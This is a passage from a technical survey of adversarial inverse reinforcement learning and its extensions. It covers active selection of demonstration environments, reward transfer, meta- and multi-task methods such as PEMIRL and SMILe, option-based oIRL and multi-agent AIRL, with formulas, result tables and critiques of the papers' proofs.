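| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| Half-Cheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Demonstrations from several environments helped on all three robots, even when the environments were chosen at random. Careful selection helped further in the maze and on Swimmer but not on the other two tasks. Swimmer is a weak test of transfer, because a policy copied directly from the expert still scored 130 without using any reward. In the maze, giving ordinary AIRL more demonstrations from the same environment did not significantly improve results, as one would expect if the remaining errors came from ambiguity rather than noise.

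The selection step takes a lot of computation because the number of policies the learner has to train grows with the square of the number of rounds. Kleine Buening and colleagues also found AIRL's reward estimates unstable, and they give no guarantee on how many demonstrations their method needs.

### Active selection with a guarantee

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give such a guarantee for small environments. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. In a small environment this excludes no reward function, since each state-action pair can have its own feature. They also assume that the expert is soft-optimal with a known temperature. If the temperature is wrong or the expert is imperfect, the guarantee still holds, but with an extra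 error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

The learner has a fixed list of environments with known dynamics and works in two phases.

1. In the warm-up, it requests demonstrations from each environment in turn until its estimate of the weights is reliable enough to guide the next phase.
2. In the active phase, it estimates how much each environment would reveal about the reward beyond what it already knows. It requests demonstrations from the most informative one, updates the weights, and repeats.

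The measure of information is how much the optimal policy in an environment changes when the weights change slightly. Shaping changes don't affect the optimal policy, so they carry no information. In the two-room example, more recordings under the original wiring would only sharpen the observer's estimate of 0.9, the combined effect of rooms and buttons. The learner would therefore soon select the environment with swapped wires, and would have little reason to select one where the buttons fail 1% of the time.

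After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the largest loss in any environment on the list is of order d⋆d/(nm), up to logarithms. Here d is the number of independent directions in which the listed environments can determine the weights, and d⋆ is this number adjusted for noise in the demonstrations. The result holds only if the warm-up takes at most half the rounds and m stays below a limit. With m fixed, the loss falls as 1/n, so halving it takes about twice as many demonstrations, compared with four times as many in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's earlier analysis.

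The number of environments on the list affects only the warm-up. If the learner instead keeps cycling through all the environments, the comparable bound replaces d with the number of environments, because the learner keeps returning to environments that provide no new information. In an environment that is not on the list, the learner incurs an additional loss from any part of the reward that none of the listed environments reveals. More demonstrations from the listed environments cannot reduce this loss.

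Villin and colleagues tested the method on 100 random mazes with 49 cells each. Active selection without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. Their claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result, but the guarantee does not cover the version without a warm-up, because the proof needs one. The full two-phase method, which used a third of the budget for the warm-up, caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

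A second test used small random environments. The learner collected 100 demonstrations from ten of them, some similar and some isolated from the rest. New agents then trained on its reward in 1,000 unseen environments. The worst loss was 0.126 without a warm-up and 0.136 with one, compared with 0.165 for Kleine Buening and colleagues' selection rule, 0.196 for cycling through the environments, and 0.244 for staying in one. When all ten environments provided the same information, selection made no difference.

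The active learner often picked mazes whose goals were walled off. In such a maze, a soft-optimal expert, which maximises reward plus entropy, wanders evenly among the cells it can reach, and this shows that those cells all have the same reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues had dismissed unsolvable mazes as yielding no information. Whether these mazes are informative depends on the demonstrator. A person who sees that the goal is unreachable may stop or search near the wall, and the learner would misread either response.

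### Solving the source and the target together

Often the observer has demonstrations from only one environment and wants a policy for a particular target environment. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) consider this case when there are recorded transitions from the target but no expert. They remove the ambiguity in the reward by assuming that the average reward under some reference policy is known in every state. This leaves the statistical problem of how errors in the learned reward affect the policy for the target.

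The usual *modular* procedure learns the reward first, then holds it fixed while solving the target problem. The reward comes from a fitted value function that should satisfy a consistency equation in the source problem. In practice the fit is imperfect, and the residual becomes part of the target's reward.

Hao and colleagues' *coupled* procedure solves the source and target equations together, as a minimax problem. One set of functions represents the values in the two environments, and an opposing set looks for places where the equations fail. The source values can then still adjust while the program solves for the target. Near the solution, this is equivalent to adding a correction to the target equation that cancels the source residual:

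corrected target residual = target residual + (I − Π)(I − γ₁P)⁻¹ × source residual.

In this formula, P gives the source transitions under the reference policy, and Π averages a function of state and action over that policy's actions. A small error in the fitted source values changes the two terms by equal and opposite amounts. Both procedures give the same answer with perfect data. When data are limited, errors in the estimated transitions also affect both, and the correction does not remove these errors. The coupled procedure estimates more quantities at once, so Hao and colleagues do not claim that it always does better.

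They tried both procedures on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight combinations of treatments, taking "no treatment" as the anchor. The source had 2,500 recorded episodes and the target had 25,000. At a target temperature of 0.05, coupling reduced the mean squared error of the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the regret of the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. At a temperature of 0.2, regret fell from 0.0595 to 0.0570. Coupling therefore helps much more with estimating how well patients would do under the new policy than with finding the policy itself. If giving no treatment harms patients in a way that the anchor ignores, both procedures converge to the same wrong reward.

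## Meta-learning and multi-task versions

People in the same environment often have different goals, as when one driver changes lanes at the first gap and another waits for a wider one. Demonstrations usually aren't labeled with the person's goal, and a new goal may come with only one demonstration. Multi-task methods learn from the whole mixed collection of demonstrations, and meta-learning methods use it to prepare for new tasks. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) proposed PEMIRL, the main extension of AIRL to this problem. PEMIRL infers the goal from a single demonstration, and its rewards still worked after a wall moved or a robot lost the use of two legs. No theorem guarantees that it finds the true reward. Most related methods transfer a policy or a set of skills rather than a reward.

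### What plain AIRL learns from a mixture

AIRL fits one reward to all its demonstrations. In the three-state example, where S leads to A or B and both lead back, suppose three quarters of the demonstrations come from experts with a reward of 1 in A and −1 in B, and the rest come from experts with the opposite reward. The first group takes action a with probability 0.858 and the second with probability 0.142, so the pooled frequency is 0.679. The log-odds are then 0.75, and AIRL at its optimum learns a reward that is 0.83 higher in A than in B. That difference matches neither group's true gap (2 and −2) nor their weighted average, which is 1. If the groups were equal in size, the learned gap would be zero, and the reward would give a new agent no goal.

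In larger environments, the blend also varies from state to state, because each expert contributes most in the states it visits most. The pooled behaviour may then not fit any state-only reward. Yu and colleagues ran plain AIRL on demonstrations of an Ant robot that ran forwards in some recordings and backwards in others. AIRL scored 128, compared with 969 for the expert.

### A variable for the task

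PEMIRL adds a *task variable* m, a short list of numbers that represents the goal. Three parts of the program use it:

- An inference network q(m|τ) takes a demonstration τ and outputs a probability distribution over m.
- The learner's policy π(a|s,m) depends on m as well as on the state.
- The discriminator has AIRL's usual formula, with π(a|s,m) in the denominator and f(s,s',m) = g(s,m) + γh(s',m) − h(s,m).

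Yu and colleagues assume that all tasks share the same states, actions and dynamics, and that each expert is soft-optimal for its own reward. The training demonstrations aren't labeled by task, and the method isn't told how common each task is. After training, the method infers a value m̂ from one demonstration of a new task and trains a new policy on the reward for m̂. This reward is meant to have the same optimal policy as the true reward.

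### Why the task variable needs an extra term

Even with m added to the networks, training can converge to a solution that doesn't use it. If q outputs m at random, regardless of the demonstration, then m carries no information about the expert's goal. The best discriminator therefore doesn't depend on m, so neither does the learner's policy, and the result is the same blended reward that plain AIRL learns.

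To prevent this, Yu and colleagues maximise the mutual information between the task variable and the trajectory, which measures how much a trajectory reveals about m:

I(m;τ) = E[log p(m|τ) − log p(m)].

Here m comes from the distribution of tasks, and τ comes from an agent that is soft-optimal for the learned reward. Nobody can compute the true posterior p(m|τ) in a large problem, so q takes its place. The result is never larger than the true mutual information, and the shortfall is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(m|τ) and q. Since log p(m) does not depend on the networks, the term to maximise is

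L_info = E[log q(m|τ)].

For the inference network, this is ordinary supervised learning. The program picks a value of m, runs the learner with it, and trains q to recover m from the trajectory. For the reward, let F(τ,m) be the sum of f along a trajectory. The gradient is

E[log q(m|τ) × (∇F(τ,m) − E[∇F(τ',m)])],

where τ' is another trajectory with the same m. A step in this direction raises the reward of trajectories that q can easily match to their task, relative to those it can't. The estimate is unbiased only if the learner is already soft-optimal for f, and the proof assumes deterministic transitions.

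The extra term also exaggerates the differences between tasks. Suppose the three-state example has two equally common tasks, with reward gaps of 2 and −2, and each recording contains one choice in S. Even if the program is given the task for each recording, the true rewards don't maximise the combined objective. The best gap is about 3.7 when L_info has a weight of 1, as in the derivation, and 2.2 at the weight of 0.1 that Yu and colleagues used in their experiments. The distortion shrinks in longer recordings, because the task is easier to identify from them.

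### One round of training

Each round of PEMIRL has seven steps.

1. Draw two batches of unlabelled demonstrations.
2. Use q to infer m for each demonstration in the first batch. These values stand in for the unknown distribution of tasks.
3. Run the learner with each of these values, keeping m fixed for the whole episode.
4. Train q to recover m from the learner's trajectories.
5. Adjust f along the gradient of L_info.
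6. Infer m for the second batch, and train the discriminator to separate those demonstrations from the learner's trajectories.
7. Improve the policy with TRPO.

The last step of the printed algorithm uses log D as the learner's reward, although the derivation requires AIRL's log D − log(1 − D). Yu and colleagues also start q from a network they have already trained by imitation, and they give the policy a small bonus for copying the demonstrations. As in the original AIRL, the discriminator's training data include samples from the previous 20 rounds.

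### A new goal and new dynamics together

Yu and colleagues adapted Fu and colleagues' two transfer tests. In the maze, the program trains on 100 goal positions and then receives one demonstration of reaching a new goal. The wall then moves to the other side. In the second test, the Ant has to run in the demonstrated direction after its two front legs are disabled. The Ant has only two tasks, running forwards and running backwards, so only the maze tests a goal that was absent from training.

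The baselines were Meta-IL, which copies actions with a policy that depends on the inferred task, and Meta-InfoGAIL, which adds a task variable to GAIL. The scores are means over five runs.

| What the designer reuses | Maze, wall moved | Ant, two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-IL policy | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL policy | −29.4 | −51.1 |
| PEMIRL policy | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| Plain AIRL reward | −29.1 | −76.2 |
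| Meta-InfoGAIL discriminator as reward | −29.7 | −38.7 |
| PEMIRL reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

The two PEMIRL rows come from the same training, but the learned policy failed in both altered environments, while a new policy trained on the learned reward could handle them. Before the environments were altered, PEMIRL's policy performed about as well as Meta-InfoGAIL's, scoring −7.4 compared with −7.7 in the maze and 846 compared with 872 on the Ant. Training a new agent on the learned reward was also practical. It took 5.4 million steps in the altered maze and 18 million on the damaged Ant, compared with 4 million and 15 million on the true reward.

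On the Ant, the learned reward led to only 46% of the expert's score, close to the 41% that Fu and colleagues obtained for a single task. The maze result is less certain than it looks, because the appendix gives −14.1 for what appears to be the same test and doesn't explain the difference. In the same appendix, reducing m from three dimensions to one improved the score to −10.6, and five dimensions gave −15.4. When random noise moved the agent by about a centimetre per step in a 60 by 100 centimetre maze, PEMIRL scored −17.4 and Meta-IL −30.6.

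Without the mutual-information term, the score in the altered maze fell to −39.2, so the term clearly matters, but the test doesn't confirm the explanation of why it matters. If removing the term had only made training ignore m, the score should have been close to plain AIRL's −29.1, so the removal probably did other damage as well.

### Separate rewards that start from a common point

When demonstrations are labeled by task, each task can have its own reward, with a penalty that keeps the rewards similar. *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Habryka, 2018) does this for small environments with known dynamics. Each task i has its own reward weights θᵢ, and the penalty (λ/2)‖θᵢ − θ̄‖² discourages them from moving away from θ̄, the average over all tasks. The weights for a task with many demonstrations can differ more from the average, while those for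 a task with one demonstration stay near it except where the evidence is strong.

The experiment used a grid of 81 cells containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One expert wanted silver, one wanted gold, and one wanted both. The program received 1,000 demonstrations from each of two experts and between 1 and 100 from the third. It found a nearly optimal policy after two demonstrations from the third expert in all five runs, although it had to learn a separate reward for each cell. Learning from the third expert alone took at least 50 demonstrations, and several runs still had negative returns after 100. Pooling all the demonstrations to learn one reward worked for the expert who wanted both metals, but never produced a positive return for either of the others.

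For larger problems, Gleave and Habryka share initial weights between tasks, because a small change in a neural network's weights can greatly change its output. They use Reptile, a meta-learning method for finding initial weights that need only a few training steps. The program picks a task, runs several steps of AIRL on it from the current initial weights, and then moves those weights partway towards the result. The policy either starts at random for each task or continues from that task's previous policy.

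Gleave and Habryka tested this with a car in a valley with a flag on each side. Reaching one flag gave a reward of 100, and reaching the other gave a penalty of 100. If the goal was always on the same side within a task, AIRL needed only a handful of demonstrations, so meta-learning could improve little. If the goal changed sides at random between episodes, AIRL could not reliably solve even a single task after 100 demonstrations, although the state included the positions of the flags. Meta-learning then failed too, because Reptile can find a good starting point only if training from that point makes progress. Gleave and Habryka suspect mode collapse, in which an adversarially trained program learns one kind of behaviour and loses the others. They also found that new policies trained on the finished reward usually failed, even where AIRL's own policy had done well. Gleave and colleagues later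 measured the same weakness in the maze.

*Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks* (Wang, Li and Chan, 2021) applies Reptile to the policy as well as the discriminator. A simulated car chooses which gap to merge into and when. It trained on 3,000 demonstrations each of conservative and neutral driving, then adapted to aggressive driving. With about ten demonstrations of the new style, nearly every lane change succeeded. The meta-trained car also drove more like the aggressive expert than a car that had trained on both earlier styles together before adapting. The distance between its top-speed distribution and the expert's was 0.08, compared with 0.18 for the jointly trained car and 0.27 for one that learned from scratch.

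These results show that the policy adapts, at least to the one style that Wang and colleagues held out. They provide little evidence about the reward. The discriminator has no separate shaping term, so at its optimum f is the entangled reward log π(a|s). One performance measure is the total reward the car receives from its own discriminator. A car that matched the expert perfectly would receive zero, so a high total does not indicate success.

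### Conditioning on demonstrations without a reusable reward

*SMILe* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, 2019) avoids retraining for each new task. An encoder summarizes one or more demonstrations, and both the discriminator and the policy take that summary as input. Only the discriminator's loss trains the encoder, because the discriminator learns from both expert and learner examples, whereas the policy would have to discover the important features from the reward alone. SMILe trains its policy with SAC and reuses stored experience, which saves many simulation steps. Unlike PEMIRL, it requires training demonstrations grouped by task.

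In one test, a Half-Cheetah had to match a demonstrated speed, with test speeds from 0.05 to 2.95. With four demonstrations per training task, SMILe missed the target speed by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.93 for a policy that copied actions. In another test, an Ant had to work out a classification rule from up to eight demonstrations and answer by walking to one of two places. SMILe was correct 68% of the time, while the copying policy did no better than chance.

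Ghasemipour and colleagues also varied the physics of a two-legged Walker. On a scale where 0 is a policy trained on the standard robot and 1 is an expert trained on the altered one, SMILe scored 0.71 and the copying policy −0.40. Unlike in PEMIRL's test, SMILe was given expert demonstrations under the new physics. SMILe's discriminator, like GAIL's, is an ordinary classifier, so it can't supply a reward for an environment without an expert.

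*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023) proposes MH-AIRL, which combines a task variable with a two-level policy. The upper level chooses a skill, such as moving left, and the lower level carries it out. All tasks share the skills, so a demonstration of one task also helps with others. During training, the program infers the task and the sequence of skills from unlabelled demonstrations. In the tests it receives the task variable directly, so the test scores don't measure how well it would identify a new task from a demonstration.

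| Task | Expert | MH-AIRL | Same method without the task variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, varying target speed | 377 | 293 | 127 |
| Walker, varying body mass | 400 | 358 | 225 |
| Ant, varying goal | 1,593 | 1,531 | 534 |
| Kitchen, varying order of four chores | 400 | 353 | 84 |

The last column shows that blending tasks hurts performance, even with a flexible two-level policy. MH-AIRL also learned better than PEMIRL and SMILe on all four tasks. But these tasks have several stages, which suits a method with skills, and Chen, Tamboli and colleagues never retrained an agent on the learned reward. In the transfer test, they moved the skills to new mazes and trained the agent on the mazes' own reward for reaching the goal. The agent learned much faster with the skills, so skills can transfer in this way, but the test provides no evidence about whether the learned reward transfers.

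### Sub-tasks that change during an episode

A robot that fetches a block has to reach for it, grip it and lift it, and each stage may need its own reward. Yoo and Seo (2022), in *Learning Multi-Task Transferable Rewards via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, represent the current sub-task with a variable c, which a network infers at each step from the previous sub-task and the latest state and action. All tasks share the reward term, which depends on the state, the action and c. A new task can then combine familiar sub-tasks in a different order.

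SEAIRL extends Qureshi and colleagues' EAIRL. Its shaping term is also the empowerment of a state, but measured separately for each sub-task. On ten robot-arm tasks with random object positions, it succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 46% for the best alternative. After training on five scenarios and moving to five others, it succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 72%. It had no clear advantage on simple walking and hopping.

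Yoo and Seo present the second result as evidence that the reward transfers. They don't report how a policy trained from scratch performs on the frozen reward, so the gain could also come from the pretrained policy and its sub-tasks. The theoretical objection to EAIRL applies here too, because the method doesn't make the empowerment match the expert's soft value.

### Large populations

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables*, extend PEMIRL's design to settings with many agents, such as taxi drivers competing for passengers. A mean field game replaces the other agents with the share of the population in each state, so the reward depends on that distribution as well as on the agent's own state and action. The task variable stands for an unrecorded preference, such as one for long trips. They include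 the mutual-information term for the same reason as PEMIRL. When they applied the method to taxi pricing with real passenger demand, they reported a large increase in drivers' average profit, but this doesn't establish that the inferred preferences are the drivers' own.

The table compares how the methods share information. The last column gives what the published tests reused.

| Method | Needs task labels in training | Shared between tasks | Adapted to a new task | Reused in tests |
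|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMIRL | no | all networks | task variable, from one demonstration | reward, under new dynamics |
| Penalty towards the average | yes | average reward | reward weights | reward, under the same dynamics |
| Reptile with AIRL, 2018 | yes | initial reward network | reward network and policy | mainly failed |
| Meta-AIRL for driving | yes | initial discriminator and policy | both networks | policy |
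| SMILe | yes | all networks | summary of demonstrations | policy |
| MH-AIRL | no | skills and all networks | task variable, which the tester supplies | policy and skills |
| SEAIRL | no | reward and policy for each sub-task | order of sub-tasks | policy and reward together |

### Which theorems carry over

If the program knows the task behind every demonstration, AIRL's recovery theorem applies to each task separately, because fixing m leaves an ordinary AIRL discriminator. If the theorem's premises hold for every task, then

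g(s,m) = r(s,m) + c(m),

where c(m) is a constant for each task. When all tasks have the same dynamics, one check of the links is enough for all of them. With random transitions, the rank condition replaces the condition on links, and the discriminator again may have no exact optimum.

The constants are harmless as long as the task stays the same, but the learned rewards can't be used to tell whether a state is better for one person than for another. The constants would also matter if the task variable could change during an episode and the agent could influence the change, because the agent would then gain reward by staying in whichever sub-task happened to have the higher constant.

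Adding tasks does not make up for a missing link between states. In the three-state example without a "stay" action, each task has one harmful number that its demonstrations leave undetermined, so 100 tasks leave 100 such numbers. By contrast, when one expert is observed in several environments, each new environment adds evidence about the same reward.

Other tasks can still help by showing what kind of reward to expect. If every task in a maze has one goal and the program has learned this, a single demonstration that ends at the goal may be enough to identify the reward. But the program has to learn the pattern from ambiguous rewards, and none of the methods includes a check that it has learned the right one.

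The Walker tests of SMILe and MH-AIRL come closer to resolving the ambiguity, because the robot's goal stays the same while its body changes. Given suitable dynamics, such data could identify even an action-dependent reward. That would require one reward term shared by all the bodies and a separate shaping term for each, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' version of AIRL. SMILe and MH-AIRL instead let every term depend on the task.

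### Recovering tasks without labels

When the recordings have no labels, a proof of recovery would also have to show that the program can sort them into the right tasks, which is sometimes impossible. Suppose each recording in the three-state example contains only one choice in S, and half of all the recorded choices are a. The experts could form two equal groups that take a with probabilities 0.858 and 0.142, two equal groups with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, or a single group that takes a half the time. All three explanations fit the recordings perfectly. The mutual-information term would favour the most extreme split, because that split makes the tasks easiest to recognise.

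Longer recordings help because all the choices in one recording come from the same expert. With two groups there are three unknowns, namely the share of the first group and each group's probability of taking a. An expert can take a anywhere from 0 to n times in a recording of n choices, which gives the observer n independent frequencies. The observer therefore needs at least three choices per recording, and three are enough in this example. With more groups, the observer would need longer recordings.

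None of these papers proves that its method recovers the reward when the program has to infer the task. PEMIRL's first lemma shows only that a fully trained learner produces the trajectories that its current reward implies, which also holds for wrong rewards. Chen, Tamboli and colleagues show that their inference procedure improves a lower bound on the likelihood of the demonstrations, but many rewards and groupings can give the same likelihood. They also state that Fu and colleagues' proof carries over if the state includes the current skill, but this assumes that the program already knows the task and the skills.

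### When the program infers the wrong task

An error in the task variable m̂ is different from an error in the reward. Even if the reward for m̂ is perfectly disentangled from the dynamics, a wrong m̂ makes it the reward for a different task, and a new agent will competently pursue the wrong goal in every target environment.

In the three-state example with two equally common and opposite tasks, an observer who sees one choice picks the wrong task 14% of the time. The error rate falls to 5% after three choices and 2% after five. These figures assume that the observer knows both rewards exactly. Each mistake reverses the agent's preference between A and B.

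A mistaken inference does less harm when the reward is minus the distance to a goal. If the inferred goal is δ away from the true one, the reward is off by at most δ in any state, so an agent trained on it loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) in discounted reward plus entropy bonus. PEMIRL draws a single m̂ from q, so when the inference is uncertain, an unlucky draw can give the agent a wrong reward with no sign of that uncertainty. If the agent can't gather more evidence, it does better on average by training on the probability-weighted average of the plausible rewards, because expected total reward is linear in the reward function.

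Even a perfect inference network can't distinguish tasks whose demonstrations look the same in the source environment. In the simple simulator described earlier, for example, no demonstration could show whether a runner is rewarded for speed or distance.

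## Versions for hierarchical policies and for several agents

Some extensions of AIRL let the learner choose among sub-policies, such as one for walking to a door and another for opening it. Others learn from several experts who act together. Both make it harder to keep the environment's contribution out of the reward term, because a state's value also depends on which sub-policy is running or on what the other agents do.

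### Options

An *option* is a sub-policy π_ω(a|s) with a set of states in which the agent may start it and a probability β_ω(s) of stopping on arrival in state s. When an option stops, a *policy over options* picks the next one. In a maze with a row of lava, one option might lead to the gap in the lava and another from the gap to the goal. The skills in MH-AIRL, the multi-task method with a two-level policy, play a similar role.

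*OptionGAN* (Henderson, Chang and colleagues, 2017) gives each option its own reward as well as its own policy. Each option lasts a single step. A gating network picks an option based on the state, and that option supplies both the action and the reward. The rewards come from ordinary classifiers that take only states as input, and training pushes the gate towards the option whose classifier has the smallest error.

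The transfer test used demonstrations from simulated robots at 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5 times Earth's gravity to train a learner at normal gravity. On Half-Cheetah, the learner scored 2,219 with four options, compared with 1,296 with a single reward and policy. The expert scored 4,157. Scores on Hopper and Walker also improved. But the classifiers kept training alongside the learner in the target environment, so the test does not show that a finished reward can be reused. Like GAIL's discriminator, these classifiers become uninformative once the learner matches the experts.

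### oIRL

Venuto, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *oIRL*, combined options with AIRL's discriminator to get rewards that would survive a change of dynamics. Each option ω has its own discriminator:

D_ω(s,a,s') = exp(f_ω(s,a,s')) / (exp(f_ω(s,a,s')) + π_ω(a|s)), with f_ω(s,a,s') = g_ω(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The shaping term h is meant to equal V_Ω(s), the value of state s when any option can be chosen. The demonstrations don't need option labels, because the program estimates them from the learner's policy over options. The loss for each step also includes the discounted loss of a simulated next step, weighted by the probabilities that the option continues or stops.

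Their Theorem 1 states that g_ω(s) = r_ω(s) + c_ω, where r_ω is the option's true reward and c_ω is a constant for that option. It assumes deterministic transitions, linked states, a state-only reward, and an optimal discriminator. The proof also implicitly assumes that the learner's options match the expert's.

The proof has a gap where options start and stop. Let V_ω(s) be the value of acting in s under option ω. If the expert is soft-optimal within each option, then

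log π_ω(a|s) = r_ω(s) + γU_ω(s') − V_ω(s),

where U_ω(s') = (1 − β_ω(s'))V_ω(s') + β_ω(s')V_Ω(s') allows for the option stopping on arrival. The proof replaces both U_ω and V_ω with V_Ω. This is harmless if all options are worth the same in every state, but then it doesn't matter which one the agent chooses. Otherwise, even if each option had its own shaping term, the lemma about linked states would give

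g_ω(s) = r_ω(s) + β_ω(s)[V_Ω(s) − V_ω(s)] + constant.

The learned reward therefore includes a bonus for reaching states where the option stops. Suppose the first option in the lava maze always stops at the gap, where choosing freely among options is worth 7 and following the old option is worth 2. The learned reward at the gap is then 5 too high. This excess depends on the route from the gap to the goal in the source maze, so the reward is still entangled with the dynamics. With one shaping term for all options, as in oIRL, the discriminators usually can't all reach their optimum at once.

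As with sub-tasks that change during an episode, the agent gains by staying in the option with the highest constant. Venuto and colleagues bound the error in the options' values by the largest constant, but the agent receives a constant at every step, so the error can reach the largest constant divided by 1 − γ.

Transfer to new dynamics still has a clear meaning with options, because the designer can treat the current option as part of the state, so that only the environment changes. However, the experiments reused the trained *policy* and did not include training a new agent on the learned reward.

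| Target environment | AIRL | oIRL, 2 options | oIRL, 4 options | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, legs twice as long | −11.6 | 4.7 | −1.7 | 142.9 |
| Ant, one leg disabled | 134.3 | 122.6 | 167.1 | 335.4 |
| Lava maze, gap moved | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Maze, barrier changed | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Long-legged Ant in a maze | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Long-legged Ant pushing a block | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

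The scores are means over 100 runs for the Ant and 10 for the first two mazes. Options helped most in tasks with distinct stages, such as moving a block out of the way and then walking to the goal. On the Ant with a disabled leg, the two-option version did worse than AIRL. These results support reusing a policy built from options, but they don't test Theorem 1.

### Other agents as part of the dynamics

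In a *Markov game*, the standard model for several agents, the next state depends on everyone's actions, and each agent i has its own reward rᵢ. If the other agents follow fixed policies, agent i faces an ordinary decision problem with the dynamics

Tᵢ(s'|s,aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s) P(s'|s,aᵢ,a₋ᵢ),

where a₋ᵢ stands for the others' actions, π₋ᵢ for their policies, and P for the physical transition probabilities. The sum runs over everything the others might do. An expert's behaviour is therefore optimal only given how the others behave. Unpredictable partners also make transitions random for agent i, even in a deterministic environment, so linked states no longer guarantee that the reward is identified.

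For agent i, a new partner is equivalent to a change of dynamics if the partner's policy is fixed and agent i's reward depends only on the state. Optimizing a reward identified up to a constant then gives the best response to any such partner. This does not hold if the reward depends on the partner's actions.

Suppose two people meet in a corridor and each keeps to their own left or right. Each gets a reward of 3 if they keep to the same side and pass, and 0 if they block each other. Both are soft-optimal and have settled on keeping right, which each does 93% of the time. An observer watching one person might infer a reward of 2.58 for keeping right, the log-odds of that choice. If the next partner always keeps left, the person would still keep right 93% of the time under the inferred reward, but would keep left 95% of the time under the true one. The observer could avoid this mistake by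 recording "passed" and "blocked" as states and letting the reward depend only on them.

Transfer is harder to define when all the agents adapt to the new environment. Each agent's best policy then depends on the others' new policies, so the relevant solution is an *equilibrium*, in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. The corridor game has three soft-optimal equilibria: both people keep right 93% of the time, both keep left 93% of the time, or both choose evenly. Even the exact reward is not enough to predict which one a new pair will reach.

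Inferring rewards from an equilibrium is also ambiguous. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many reward structures can explain the same Nash equilibrium when there is no entropy bonus, and that these may even describe different kinds of game. They turn to games with an entropy bonus because these yield a unique equilibrium. In the corridor, the equilibrium is unique only if the bonus is strong enough compared with the payoff. At temperature 1 with a payoff of 2 or less, the only equilibrium is for the agents to choose each option with equal probability, but with a payoff of 3 there are three equilibria.

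### Multi-agent AIRL

Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) introduced MA-AIRL, the main extension of AIRL to Markov games, in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They needed an equilibrium that allows for mistakes and assigns a definite probability to each joint action, so they defined the *logistic stochastic best response equilibrium* (LSBRE). The definition uses a hypothetical process in which the agents in a given state take turns revising their actions. Agent i sees the others' current actions and picks aᵢ with probability proportional to exp(λQᵢ), where λ controls how reliably it picks the better action. If this continues indefinitely, the frequencies of the joint actions converge to a single distribution. For a game that lasts several steps, the construction starts at the last step and works backwards.

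In the corridor with λ = 1, the two people in the LSBRE pass each other 95% of the time, split evenly between right and left. A pair that has settled on the right is therefore not following an LSBRE of the true reward. Yu and colleagues assume that the experts follow an LSBRE, so their theory would not cover this pair.

Each agent in MA-AIRL has its own discriminator, with the learner's policy qᵢ in the denominator:

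Dᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(fᵢ) + qᵢ(aᵢ|s)), with fᵢ = gᵢ(s,aᵢ) + γhᵢ(s') − hᵢ(s).

Training follows AIRL's usual loop for all the agents at once and does not require specifying whether they are cooperating or competing.

Yu and colleagues prove that, with the others' policies held fixed, each agent's LSBRE policy solves a single-agent problem with an entropy bonus. Because the joint likelihood of the experts' actions is intractable, they replace it with the *pseudolikelihood*, the product of each agent's action probability given the others' actions. They justify this by proving that, as the number of demonstrations from an LSBRE grows without limit, the pseudolikelihood equations have a solution that approaches the maximiser of the joint likelihood.

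Neither theorem shows that gᵢ equals the true reward up to a constant. The most likely reward need not be unique, and because gᵢ depends on the action, shaping remains undetermined. The discriminator also doesn't match the theory, which uses agent i's probabilities *given the others' actions*, whereas qᵢ depends only on the state. At the optimum, fᵢ is therefore log qᵢ(aᵢ|s), which does not depend on what the others do. For the corridor pair, this means fᵢ wrongly favors the right.

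The experiments used three small simulated tasks, with 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each. In the first, three agents spread out to cover three landmarks. In the second, a speaker guides a listener to a landmark. In the third, an adversary tries to keep an agent away from its target. Yu and colleagues measured how well the learned rewards correlated with the true ones and compared MA-AIRL with MA-GAIL, a multi-agent version of GAIL.

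| Task | MA-AIRL, linear correlation | MA-GAIL, linear correlation | MA-AIRL, rank correlation | MA-GAIL, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering landmarks | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Speaker and listener | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Keep-away | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

MA-AIRL also imitated the experts slightly better than MA-GAIL did. On the landmark task it scored −47.5, compared with −52.8 for MA-GAIL, −43.2 for the experts and −391.3 for random behaviour. The high correlations suggest that the learned rewards track the true ones in the original tasks. They give little evidence about transfer, because Yu and colleagues changed neither the dynamics nor the players before training new agents on the rewards. Harmless shaping can also lower a plain correlation, though it doesn't affect EPIC distance.

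In *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020) propose a more scalable version of MA-AIRL, which they criticise for needing a lot of experience and for having been tested only with a few agents.

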